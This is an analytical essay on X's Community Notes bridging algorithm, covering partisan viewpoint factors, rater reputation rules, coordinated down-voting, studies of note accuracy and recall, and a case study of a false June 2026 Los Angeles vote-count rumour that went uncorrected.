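Calling f a political viewpoint is an interpretation, because the fit finds whatever division best explains the ratings. Early evidence that this division would be partisan in the United States came from Allen, Martel and Rand's study of the pilot, *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). As Bouchaud and Ramaciotti summarise it, partisanship strongly predicted how contributors rated, and contributors preferred to challenge posts by their political opponents. Contributors also rated notes by their own side as more helpful, according to Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026).

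Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested the interpretation in 13 countries. They placed X accounts on political scales based on which members of parliament the accounts followed, and separately fitted the Community Notes model to 133 million ratings. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of the notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. Across the 13 countries, an account's position on its country's main political divide predicted the sign of the factor for notes on its posts with an average accuracy of 0.81, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

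The main divide differs by country. In Japan and Brazil, the factor also correlated with attitudes towards elites and institutions. Notes that "bridge" in different countries may therefore have gained agreement between different kinds of opponents. In the United States, the method comes close to finding agreement between Republicans and Democrats, although X never asks users which party they support.

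Notes on the subjects that divide the parties most seldom pass. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give the share of US notes that became Helpful by subject:

| Subject of the note | Share that became Helpful |
|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and impersonation | 39.0% |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 11.7% |
| Presidential candidates and parties | 6.0% |
| Israel–Palestine conflict | 5.5% |

Of the posts by Kamala Harris's campaign on which someone had proposed a note, fewer than 0.1% had one rated Helpful. For posts by Elon Musk, who owns X, the figure was 3%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system fails by design on the most polarising content. The figures alone don't show how many good notes were withheld, since some of those withheld must have been mere opinion or wrong. But a correct note that one party resents would be withheld too.

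Andreou and Sirivianos think that one viewpoint factor is not enough. Wojcik and colleagues tested a second factor in 2022 but kept only one, because on their small dataset the second reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Using about 2.3 million notes, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second factor clearly improved predictions of ratings that the model had not used, while a third added little. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two conservatives may disagree sharply about a note on vaccines if only one of them trusts those institutions. A model with only a left–right factor places them at the same point, so it gives little weight to their agreement on a note.

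To measure the effect of this, they looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters along the first line. X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line, the trust divide, but only 11.7% of those at its far ends. Adding the second factor to the model did not raise the scores of the unpublished notes, so some of them may have been less helpful. But a single-factor score doesn't show that people at one end of the trust divide did find these notes helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos say that whether X should publish them anyway is a design choice.

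### Whether the selected notes appealed to both parties

A model that fits contributors' ratings well may still select notes that ordinary users don't like. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues tested this by surveying 15,935 Twitter users from outside the programme, using 46 notes. Some respondents saw only a post, others saw the post with its note, and a third group saw both and judged how helpful the note was.

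Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes somewhat or extremely helpful, so the notes had broad appeal despite a large partisan gap. The minimum formula would score them a little under 0.5.

An earlier survey, in December 2021, compared several ways of choosing notes. Democrats found the notes chosen by the formula about 3 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. The formula improved ratings most among Republicans, the group less friendly to the notes, which is what a bridging rule is meant to do.

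The notes also changed what people believed. In the 2022 survey, respondents who saw a selected note were 26% less likely to agree with the claim in the post, and the effect did not differ significantly between the parties. In the 2021 survey, the reduction was 41% for notes chosen by the formula and 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The programme's own staff produced these results. They are better evidence that the notes were persuasive than that they were accurate, since a persuasive note that wrongly contradicted a true post would also have reduced agreement with it. Independent researchers have since checked the accuracy of published notes directly.

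### Rules added since 2022

Most raters on both sides can approve a note that contains a mistake only a few knowledgeable raters spot. To catch such mistakes, X uses the reasons that raters tick. Community Notes (2025) documents that if raters use the tag "Incorrect" surprisingly often when the model would not expect them to, the note needs a higher score, and a strong enough signal blocks it altogether. X uses a similar calculation to check whether raters agree that a note is abusive.

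The "Incorrect" rule is the closest the scoring comes to checking accuracy, but it still depends on raters' opinions. If neither side knows that a note is wrong, few people will tick the tag. Sources also affect the outcome only through raters' opinions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found links in 96% of notes, and US notes that cited professional fact-checkers became Helpful 21.3% of the time, compared with 15.2% for US notes in general. The formula gives no credit for citations, so raters must have liked those notes better, whether for their sources or for other qualities. Right-leaning writers who cited fact-checkers had the highest rate, 26.9%, compared with 17.6% for left-leaning writers who cited them.

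X has also made it easier to reject a note. Since February 2025, a note becomes Not Helpful if at least three raters from each side have rated it, its average rating is 0.4 or lower on both sides, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or lower. Unlike the score i_n, this rule sets a separate condition for each side, so low ratings from only one side are not enough to reject a note.

Community Notes used a single calculation in 2022 and now uses several. A Core model covers countries where the programme is well established, such as the United States, and an Expansion model covers places where it has recently launched. Topic models fit the same formula to the ratings on one subject at a time, which makes sense because people who disagree on one subject may agree on another. The software sorts posts into topics by keywords and then by a classifier trained on the results. Since March 2025,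 a note that meets the standard for Helpful has had to wait for more ratings if its topic model has too few for a confident score.

Andreou and Sirivianos also list models for particular groups of raters and a "Gaussian" method of combining ratings. Community Notes announced the Gaussian method as an experiment that might surface many more helpful notes, and at first showed the resulting notes only to a random test group. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, the pilot dates from November 2025 and was meant to answer complaints that notes came too late. All of these models still give each rater and each note a single viewpoint factor.

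### Whose ratings count

X has also filtered raters from the start. In the 2022 design, the software fits the model twice. The first fit gives notes provisional labels. The software then drops anyone whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with writers whose own notes did badly, and fits the model again to the remaining ratings. The filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. Only ratings made before a note had a label counted towards the match, so that people could not copy the result. The topic models skip this filter because it would leave them with too little data.

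Since September 2022, Community Notes has used a second kind of reputation, called "Rating Impact", to decide who can write notes. It rises when a contributor's ratings agree with a note's final status and falls when they disagree. New contributors need a minimum score to write notes, and writers lose that right if three of their last five notes end up Not Helpful.

Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that this rewards people for guessing the outcome. They reconstructed the viewpoint factors week by week and compared the months before and after the change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who stayed in it moved closer to the centre, with their average factor falling from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and those predicted from their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

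These raters became less partisan, but they may have done so by anticipating what the larger camp would accept. If so, the two sides were no longer judging separately, and their agreement became weaker evidence that a note was right. The data aren't enough to determine with certainty whether raters did this or became less partisan in their own judgment. The new rule applied to everyone, so the study has no unaffected group for comparison, although it did find that people who had lived through the change shifted more than newcomers did. The rule also penalizes dissenters less than it may seem to, because an undecided note has no final status to disagree with, and most notes on divisive subjects stay undecided.

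Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by consistency instead. Their method first accounts for each rater's leniency and viewpoint, then gives more weight to people whose remaining errors vary little. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority could therefore keep full influence. The method also predicted new ratings better than X's own algorithm.

### Biased raters and organised ones

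Nobody knows which notes on X deserve to be shown, so we can't count the algorithm's mistakes directly. Truong and colleagues instead simulated raters and notes. They gave each note a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint, generated ratings from those numbers, and ran X's code to see whether it could recover the numbers. In a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the code did very well, leaving only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished.

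Ratings on X are much sparser than that. When the simulation copied the real pattern, with 1.8 million ratings spread over 20,000 notes, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished in most settings. The figure rose to over 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. Results improved when people mainly rated notes from the other side, which fits the idea that opponents' approval is most informative.

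Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. The filter removed these raters when there were few of them. When they made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the outcome so far that the filter no longer counted them as wrong, and the system broke down. When they targeted only notes of one viewpoint, a share of about 20% could block nearly all of those notes without affecting the other side's. A polarised crowd was easier to disrupt, and in the worst case 5% was enough to do it.

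These percentages depend on the invented raters. The simulation also gives no information about factual accuracy, because "true helpfulness" is only the number used to generate the ratings. Without hostile raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than a perfect selection. Most of the errors were good notes that were never published.

Some accounts ask their followers to vote notes down. *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a note that refuted a post about Jacqueline Kennedy by an account named Shadow of Ezra. The note became Helpful after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 followers on Telegram, a messaging service, to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The appeal may not have caused this, since notes also lose their status without any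 campaign. The article reports at least twenty similar appeals from Shadow of Ezra and a second channel.

Community Notes has announced a check against coordination that uses population sampling. It looks for notes that are about to become Helpful, and so be displayed, but score significantly worse with randomly sampled raters. An organised group that chooses which notes to rate can't control who is in the sample. Because the check, as announced, applies to notes about to be displayed, it can stop a group from pushing a bad note up but would not rescue a good one that a group has voted down.

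## How accurate the published notes are

X's scoring formula uses no information about whether a note is true, so someone outside the system has to check the accuracy of the notes it selects. In the best-known check, published by John Ayers and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA in 2024, notes about COVID-19 vaccines did very well. According to *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, a news release from their university, UC San Diego, 657 of 45,783 notes from the year to 12 December 2023 dealt with COVID-19 vaccination.

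The team's graders, working with an infectious disease physician and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205 of these notes against the scientific evidence. They rated 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5%, a single note, inaccurate. A partially accurate note was one that dealt with a conclusion scientists still debate. The graders agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before discussing their differences, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

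One error in a sample of 205 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.7%, which is still low. The subject probably made the notes easier to get right. About half of them responded to claims about side effects and 37% to conspiracy theories, while only 5% dealt with how well the vaccines work. One of the study's co-authors said that the notes typically addressed obvious misinformation. It is easier to be right about a conspiracy theory than about a disputed statistic, and most political questions have no equivalent of a virologist whose verdict would settle them.

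Other graders have looked at a wider range of subjects. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study from ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, judged the 50 notes with the most helpful ratings by X's own criteria for a good note. More than three-quarters were easy to understand and addressed the claim in the post, but only 64% fully met the standard for citing reliable sources. The vaccine study rated sources more favourably, finding them highly or moderately credible in 93% of notes. Neither figure measures accuracy, since a note can be right and badly sourced.

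### Comparing notes with professional fact-checks

Another way to grade notes is to compare them with professional fact-checks of the same claims. In *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022) did this for the Birdwatch pilot, using data up to September 2021. They matched 2,208 tweets that had notes to published fact-checks of similar claims. For 1,793 of these, the fact-checkers had reached a clear verdict on whether the claim was credible. The majority of note writers agreed with that verdict on 1,492 tweets and disagreed on 232, and they were evenly split on the other 69.

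That is 83% agreement. Calling every tweet misleading would have produced 89%, because fact-checkers had rated the claim not credible in 1,593 of the 1,793 cases. The note writers came close to doing this. Of the 200 tweets whose claims the fact-checkers rated credible or mostly credible, they called 170 misleading.

Some of the 170 disagreements were not errors by the note writers. Saeed and colleagues found that the most common cause was a tweet containing several claims, where the note and the fact-check addressed different ones. One tweet asked in disbelief whether Joe Biden thought he had entered the Senate 120 years ago. The fact-checkers correctly confirmed that Biden had said it, and the note correctly explained that it was a joke. Some of the matches between tweets and fact-checks were also wrong. In a test set of 75 tweets with a known match, the workers who did the matching found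 the right one for 63.

The study predates the bridging rule, so it doesn't measure how well that rule selects notes. It does show that approval is a poor guide when only one camp rates the notes. Saeed and colleagues compared raters' opinions of the notes' sources with scores from NewsGuard, a service whose journalists assess websites. Of the 656 notes with both, 238 cited sites that the journalists scored highly and most raters considered low quality. One note pointed out that Biden was president and linked to PolitiFact and the Associated Press, and 12 of its 14 raters called these sources unreliable.

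### Precision and recall

All of the vaccine study's figures describe notes already attached to posts, so they measure *precision* (the share of shown notes that are accurate), not *recall* (the share of accurate notes that the system shows). A system can score very well on one and badly on the other.

This example uses invented numbers to compare a strict rule with a loose one. Contributors propose 1,000 notes, of which 600 are accurate and 400 are not.

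| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate notes shown | 97 | 450 |
| Inaccurate notes shown | 3 | 50 |
| Accurate notes withheld | 503 | 150 |
| Inaccurate notes withheld | 397 | 350 |
| Precision | 97 of 100 = 97% | 450 of 500 = 90% |
| Recall | 97 of 600 = 16% | 450 of 600 = 75% |

A researcher who graded only the notes published under the strict rule would report 97% accuracy and miss the 503 accurate notes that readers didn't see. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a false note does compared with a missing one. The heavier penalty in X's formula favours precision, which Wojcik and colleagues justified by saying that displaying low-quality notes would put the community and the company's reputation at risk.

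High precision also doesn't show that the agreement rule is the reason the published notes are accurate. In the table, the strict rule raises the odds that a note is accurate from 600:400 to 97:3, a likelihood ratio of about 22. But if 950 of the 1,000 proposed notes had been accurate to begin with, the same 97% precision would correspond to a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, and picking notes at random would have given 95%. Most of the credit would then belong to the people who wrote the notes. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to grade a random sample of withheld vaccine notes by the same standard, but the vaccine study graded only notes attached to posts.

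The evidence on recall is thinner and comes from contested subjects. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes and judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X had published two of the 25. If both were among the 11, recall was 18%. Notes with that many votes are likely to be the most disputed, so recall across all notes could be much higher. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, found something similar on election claims: 209 of 283 misleading posts displayed no accurate note although one existed (Fortune, 2024).

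The rule also withholds false notes. In October 2025, someone proposed a note wrongly claiming that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), X never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them for a tweet, since deleted.

Truong and colleagues measured precision as well as recall in their simulation. They counted a published note as a mistake if its true helpfulness and slant would have failed X's own thresholds, so the mistakes are failures of helpfulness or balance, not of fact. When every rater rated every note, 7% of published notes were mistakes. With realistically sparse ratings and strongly polarised notes, the share approached 80%. However, fewer bad notes got through when the raters themselves were more polarised.

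### How much the notes borrow from fact-checkers

Community Notes contributors regularly cite professional fact-checkers, though the program is often presented as a replacement for them. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2025) classified the links in 664,000 English-language notes that challenged misleading posts. At least 5% of the notes linked to a fact-checker. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated not helpful.

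Maldita.es' *Faster and more useful* (2025) reports a lower figure for all languages, with one in 27 of the roughly 1,175,000 notes proposed in 2024 linking to an accredited fact-checking organisation. That still made fact-checkers the third most cited source, after X and Wikipedia. Notes that cited them appeared 90 minutes sooner than others. According to heise online's *Fact checkers accelerate Community Notes on X*, X published 12% of the notes with such links, compared with 8.3% of all notes. Maldita.es is a Spanish fact-checking organisation and has an interest in the result, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a gap in the same direction among notes in the United States.

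Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful community moderation relies heavily on professional fact-checking. If that means linking to fact-checks, it goes too far, since 93% of the helpful notes didn't link to one. Their case is stronger for some kinds of claim. Among the 400 posts and notes they annotated by hand, notes that answered a conspiracy theory or some broader narrative were much more likely to link to a fact-check than notes about, say, a mislabelled photograph. One link to a news story can show that a picture is from 2019, but a note doesn't have room to refute the claim that Michelle Obama is a man, one of their examples.

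Counting links also misses some of the borrowing, because a contributor may read a fact-check and then cite the court record or study it mentions. For most of the tweets that Saeed and colleagues matched, a fact-check of the claim was online before anybody posted the tweet, so the note writers could have looked it up. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) describes the same pattern in experiments with Wikipedia-style editing, where laypeople were often faster than experts only because they could consult existing fact-checks.

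Goldman's point about gurus and their followers applies here. If a note's author copied a fact-check, the note's agreement with fact-checkers is no evidence that the author or the raters can find the truth unaided. The raters may still have contributed by choosing the sound note over a worse one. But part of the accuracy that studies credit to the crowd comes from journalists' research, so the crowd would be less accurate if that research stopped. Borenstein and colleagues warn of this because Meta's partnerships helped fund fact-checking organisations.

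Citing a fact-checker doesn't persuade everyone, either. In a sample of 20,000 notes with at least 50 ratings each, Borenstein and colleagues found that notes with fact-checking links had higher average ratings. Raters were more likely to praise the sources in these notes, but also more likely to mark them as missing or unreliable. The raters who object probably already distrust fact-checkers, and these are the readers a bridging rule most needs to reach.

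### How long the agreement lasts

X keeps recalculating a note's score as new ratings arrive, so a note can win approval from both sides and later lose it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared.

The odds of disappearing were roughly a sixth higher for notes on political and health posts, while notes on science and the economy were less likely to disappear. Notes also disappeared more often when the post's author had a verified account, had many followers or leaned left.

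To find out why, the study compared ratings in the four hours before a note appeared with those in the four hours after. It also sorted raters by how often they had previously agreed with the note's writer. The table shows the immediate change when a note appeared. The last four rows give the change in upvotes minus downvotes per 15 minutes.

| | Notes that stayed | Notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
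| Number of ratings | +17% | +90% |
| Balance among all raters | +0.154 | +0.503 |
| Balance among raters similar to the writer | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Balance among general raters | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Balance among raters unlike the writer | −0.011 | −0.083 |

The notes that disappeared gained more net upvotes than the ones that stayed, perhaps partly because net upvotes grow with the number of ratings. If a note goes from 7 upvotes and 3 downvotes in one period to 13 and 7 in the next, its net upvotes rise from 4 to 6 while its approval falls from 70% to 65%. The formula responds to approval rates, and new upvotes from the writer's usual allies barely raise the helpfulness score.

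Raters unlike the writer supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period. Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ratings these people gave after a note appeared, and the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose more than those of any other group. They conclude that notes disappear much more because of polarised or strategic rating than because of poor quality.

The rerun alone doesn't establish that conclusion. Removing a group's mostly negative ratings tends to raise a note's score whether or not the group was right, and in a bridging system opponents' ratings are the most informative. Chuai and colleagues also argue that poor sourcing doesn't explain the objections, because raters unlike the writer turned against notes that cited high-quality websites. They add that earlier research, including the vaccine study, found the selected notes to be accurate, which makes it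 unlikely that 30% of them were bad. These arguments are reasonable, but the vaccine study covered one subject with an unusually clear standard of truth. Nobody in these studies graded the vanished notes, and some may have been mistakes that the second wave of raters caught. X has since begun delaying notes before displaying them, so the share that disappears may have changed.

A few very active people can also affect which notes are displayed. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that 20% of raters give about 80% of all ratings, and that the most active tenth are more partisan than the rest. When they deleted the ratings of the ten most active people, out of about 1.3 million, and reran the algorithm, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) were no longer displayed. The simulation overstates those ten people's influence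 on X today, because X normally locks a note's status after 14 days and the researchers had to remove that lock to run it.

Like Shadow of Ezra, the political influencer Jackson Hinkle has asked followers to vote notes down. De la Fuente and colleagues counted 24 such appeals by him in 2024, and half of the posts involved no longer have a note. About 30% of notes disappear anyway, and the share is higher on posts by large accounts, so the appeals may explain only a few of these losses.

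Disappearing notes also complicate the accuracy figures, because a researcher who grades the notes on display on a given day will mostly see the ones that lasted. If opponents tend to remove accurate notes on divisive subjects, precision among the remaining notes could stay high while recall falls.

### Notes that check nothing

Measuring precision assumes that each note makes a claim that is either right or wrong. In Meta's version of the programme, which uses X's open-source algorithm, people have also agreed on notes that correct nothing.

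Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed the notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the 2026 midterm elections. Meta publishes only a dashboard of recent helpful notes, and Mantzarlis, who writes for the publication Indicator, collected 6,519 notes from its data feed between 4 October and 3 November. A language model sorted the notes by subject and labelled 1,669, about a quarter, as about US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the labels by hand and agreed with 90% of those.

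Some of the political notes debunked claims by politicians, which Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to do. But many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. These notes passed the same test because people on both sides can find a note helpful even if it doesn't correct anything in the post.

When graders must label each note accurate or inaccurate, opinions fit neither label well. Suppose that of 100 published notes, 78 correct a false claim accurately, 2 get it wrong and 20 offer opinion or context that corrects nothing. Leaving out the 20 gives a precision of 78 in 80, or 97.5%, the same as for the vaccine notes. If they are included, 78% of the notes are accurate corrections. Both figures describe the notes fairly, so anyone comparing two programmes would need to know which one each study used.

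Outside researchers cannot estimate recall on Meta's platforms because the feed contains only notes that raters found helpful. Mantzarlis therefore could not see the proposed notes that the system withheld. X lets anyone download its notes and ratings, so nearly all research on withheld notes concerns X.

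## The Los Angeles ballot rumour of June 2026

Outsiders can use X's public data to follow every attempt to correct a single false claim. A rumour about the June 2026 vote for mayor of Los Angeles is an unusually clear test, because public records settled whether it was true and only one party had much reason to want it to be.

### One minute on the results page

Los Angeles held its mayoral primary on 2 June, with the top two candidates advancing to a November runoff. The leading candidates were two Democrats, Mayor Karen Bass and city council member Nithya Raman, and Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star whom Republicans favoured. The county published a first count at 8:15 p.m. and an update at about 8:35. McCullough's *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes* (2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, gives the figures.

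| Candidate | Total at 8:15 | Votes added at 8:35 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen Bass | 117,579 | 12,850 | 130,429 |
| Spencer Pratt | 86,323 | 21,870 | 108,193 |
| Nithya Raman | 61,949 | 9,521 | 71,470 |

Pratt gained more votes in this update than any other candidate. But many news sites take their results from an automated Associated Press (AP) feed, and the AP's software read the county's update in two parts. The first part added 24,834 votes to the total on those sites, including the new votes for Bass and Raman but none for Pratt or eight other candidates. About a minute later, the second part added Pratt's 21,870. Any screenshot taken in between showed the new totals for Bass and Raman beside Pratt's old one.

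On 4 June, an account on X posted that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late-night "ballot drop", and called this impossible for a candidate with around 30% support. *Ballot Drop Did NOT Give Spencer Pratt ZERO Out Of 24,000 Votes* (Duke, 2026) reproduces the post. If every ballot had a 30% chance of being for Pratt, the chance of finding none in 24,000 would indeed be less than 1 in 10^3,700, but that shows only that the 24,000 votes were not an ordinary batch of ballots. A display error explains the zero at least as well as fraud does, because nobody rigging a count has a reason to leave the victim with no votes at all.

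Elon Musk and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, spread the claim. It became more persuasive as later counts moved Pratt from second place to third. The American Bazaar (2026) gives the result as 34.3% for Bass, 28.6% for Raman and 25.8% for Pratt, which kept him out of the runoff.

Several people with access to the records refuted the rumour within days. The Miami Herald's *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026), a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, quotes the AP's explanation of the lag and a county spokesman who said Pratt had received votes in every update. Justin Grimmer, a Stanford political scientist who studies claims of election fraud, downloaded the feed and found that the second part came 41 seconds after the first.

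The most telling refutation came from Bill Essayli, who leads the federal prosecutor's office in Los Angeles under the Trump administration. Donald Trump had said that this office was investigating fraud in the California primary. On 5 June, Essayli wrote that his staff had reviewed the county's records and that the claim was false. The press office of Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, also called it a lie. Officials from opposing parties therefore agreed on the facts. Such agreement carries most weight as evidence when one side would have preferred a different answer, and the Trump administration would have welcomed proof of fraud.

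### Sixty notes and none displayed

Contributors on X did not reach the same agreement. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, Renée DiResta (2026) examined the public data as of 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total.

Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page and the feed of Decision Desk HQ, an election data company. AI programs wrote 13 of these corrections without human help. Eight other notes argued that the rumour was true, and one of them put the odds of Pratt's zero at "1 in trillions". X displayed none of the 60. NoteTracker, a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University, separates notes with too few ratings from notes on which raters are deadlocked. It classed nearly all of the 60 as "No Consensus".

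X's AI tool, which drafts notes that experienced contributors can then edit, produced a mistaken note on one of the most widely seen posts. Citing NBC News and Wikipedia, the note reported that the results showed a batch in which Pratt received no additional votes. The screenshot was genuine and matched what news sites had briefly displayed, but the tool failed to detect that the claim about it was false. Later versions of the note were accurate. Other contributors defended the rumour by writing that Grok, X's chatbot, had confirmed it. Grok had at first called the result anomalous while allowing that the data might be incomplete, and it rejected the claim only after corrections had appeared online.

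### Whether one side's disbelief blocked the corrections

DiResta argues that when one political faction wants to believe a falsehood, it can in effect veto a correction by refusing to accept it. The scoring formula makes this possible, since a note that one side rates 1.0 on average still fails if the other side averages 0.3.

DiResta used two of X's public files, the notes and their status histories. Neither contains individual ratings, so the analysis shows that raters failed to agree but not which of them objected. The result has several other possible explanations. A researcher could use X's ratings file to distinguish between them, but would need to estimate each rater's viewpoint and then count the ratings on each note by camp.

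| Explanation | What the ratings would show |
|---|---|
| One side rejected the corrections | Many ratings from both camps, high in one and low in the other |
| One side barely rated them | Very few ratings from one camp |
| The notes came too late | Notes written after most of the views, with few ratings afterwards |
| Too many notes competed | Few ratings on each note but plenty on each post, with approval from both camps |
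| The notes were poor | Low ratings from both camps, with tags such as "opinion or speculation" |

Some of these already look unlikely. If the notes had been late or had split the available ratings, most would have had too few ratings and NoteTracker would have classed them as under-rated. The 60 notes also averaged only about two per post across 29 posts, although a few posts may have had many more. Poor writing may explain some failures, but it is unlikely to explain 51 of them when every writer had access to the same evidence.

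The possibility that one camp barely rated the notes is harder to dismiss. DiResta acknowledges that who rates a note depends on who saw the post, and replies that these posts had millions of views. But view counts don't show who rated the notes. Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes Will Oremus of The Atlantic, who describes a liberal exodus from X and a remaining audience of Trump supporters who use the platform to hunt for voter fraud. If the posts circulated mostly among people who already believed the rumour, the notes may have had hundreds of negative ratings and hardly any positive ones. The formula withholds a note in that case too, but X could remedy it by inviting more left-leaning contributors to rate the note. That would not help if a large group of right-leaning raters had already rejected it.

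Even a clear split between the camps would not show what the objectors were rejecting. DiResta writes that if Trump's own prosecutor cannot convince raters, the dispute is no longer about evidence. But that prosecutor, Essayli, published his finding a day after the rumour took off, and DiResta does not list him among the notes' sources. Raters who distrust election officials may never have seen a note citing the official they were most likely to believe. An experiment could test whether the source matters by showing right-leaning contributors the same correction, attributed to either the county or Essayli.

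The objectors may also have been people who distrust institutions, whatever their party. That would fit both DiResta's description of an audience that has heard for over a decade that every referee is corrupt and the second dividing line that Andreou and Sirivianos found in the ratings.

Based on the evidence so far, DiResta's explanation is the most plausible one for most of the failures. The ratings would show how many it accounts for.

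### A bot that writes corrections

DiResta later built an AI bot to write notes about the midterm elections, and the experience shows that accurate notes can come late. DiResta explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that the bot watches for requests for notes on US elections and searches for evidence. Several models then sort the requests, draft the notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before submitting it.

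Finding evidence was harder than expected. Community Notes requires a link to a source, and many state and local government sites block automated visitors. Election officials may explain an incident on Facebook or X, but the bot often can't retrieve those posts and has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the explanation elsewhere. Rules about polling hours or identification are fairly easy to check, but a rumour usually concerns something that has just happened. Someone with direct knowledge has to investigate it, and on election day those people are busy running the election.

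This was less of a problem in the Los Angeles case. The county's figures were public from election night, before the rumour spread widely, so contributors could answer it without waiting for a journalist.

The second difficulty was the raters. DiResta, who became a rater in 2022 and still supports the programme, found that an accurate, neutrally worded note might not be published, and that even well-supported corrections on intensely partisan subjects often don't appear.

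### How often false election posts go uncorrected

DiResta wrote about the Pratt rumour because no correction had appeared, so the case shows that the rule can fail on a plain matter of record, but not how often. Two larger counts give some idea of the frequency, although neither directly measures the rule's failure rate.

In October 2026, NewsGuard published a study of X posts that spread false claims about the midterms and found that 93.1% had no Community Note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. At least four of the false claims came from Musk's account, and none of those posts had a note. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), no post had a note for 23 of the 27 claims in the study, which would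 put all 13 notes on posts about the other four.

The 93.1% is a share of posts, so it combines at least three kinds of failure. A post may have had no proposed note, the proposed notes may have been wrong, or raters may have held back a correct one. Only the last is evidence about the agreement rule. The sample may also overstate the failure rate, since a post that received a note early may have stopped spreading before NewsGuard noticed it. Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job* (2024) cites research in which posts with a note were 60% less likely to be shared.

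These claims also spread outside X. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's election tracker found the 27 claims 382 times across 12 platforms, with 55% of the appearances on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024) came closer to measuring the rule itself, since it looked only at posts on which someone had proposed a note. Its researchers searched for notes from January to August 2024 that contained words such as "ballot" or "voters", and kept the 3,192 posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings in total. Of these, 470 were in English and made checkable statements about US elections or candidates, and the researchers could match 283 to a fact-check that called the claim false or misleading. Of those 283 posts, 209 had an accurate note that X did not display.

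The report states that 74% of accurate notes were not displayed, but that figure is a share of posts (209 of 283), and some of the 283 had no accurate note to display. Twenty of the posts did show a note. If all twenty notes were accurate, 229 posts had an accurate note, and X did not display it on 209 of them, or 91%.

A shortage of ratings probably explains few of these cases, because every post had at least 150 ratings across its notes. That minimum also favours the most disputed posts. The appendix counts a note as accurate only if it linked to a fact-check, which excludes notes that cited only court records or official figures. Some raters immediately distrust notes that link to fact-checks.

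Several of the posts were also much less clear-cut than the Pratt rumour. Records can refute one post's claim that 17,123 dead people had voted in Michigan, but Musk's post that the Democratic Party's goal was to import voters was a claim about motives. A conservative who rated a note on Musk's post unhelpful might have been defending an opinion. X also withheld notes on misleading claims against Trump, which made up 16 of the 209 posts and included the claim that he was ineligible to run.

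The Center is a longstanding critic of X, which sued it unsuccessfully. Its published filters nevertheless make its figure easier to assess than NewsGuard's.

### The case for withholding the notes

When raters disagree about a note, X withholds it and takes no position on whether the post is true. But only contributors see proposed notes, so other readers of the 29 posts could not tell whether dozens of people had refuted the rumour or nobody had checked it.

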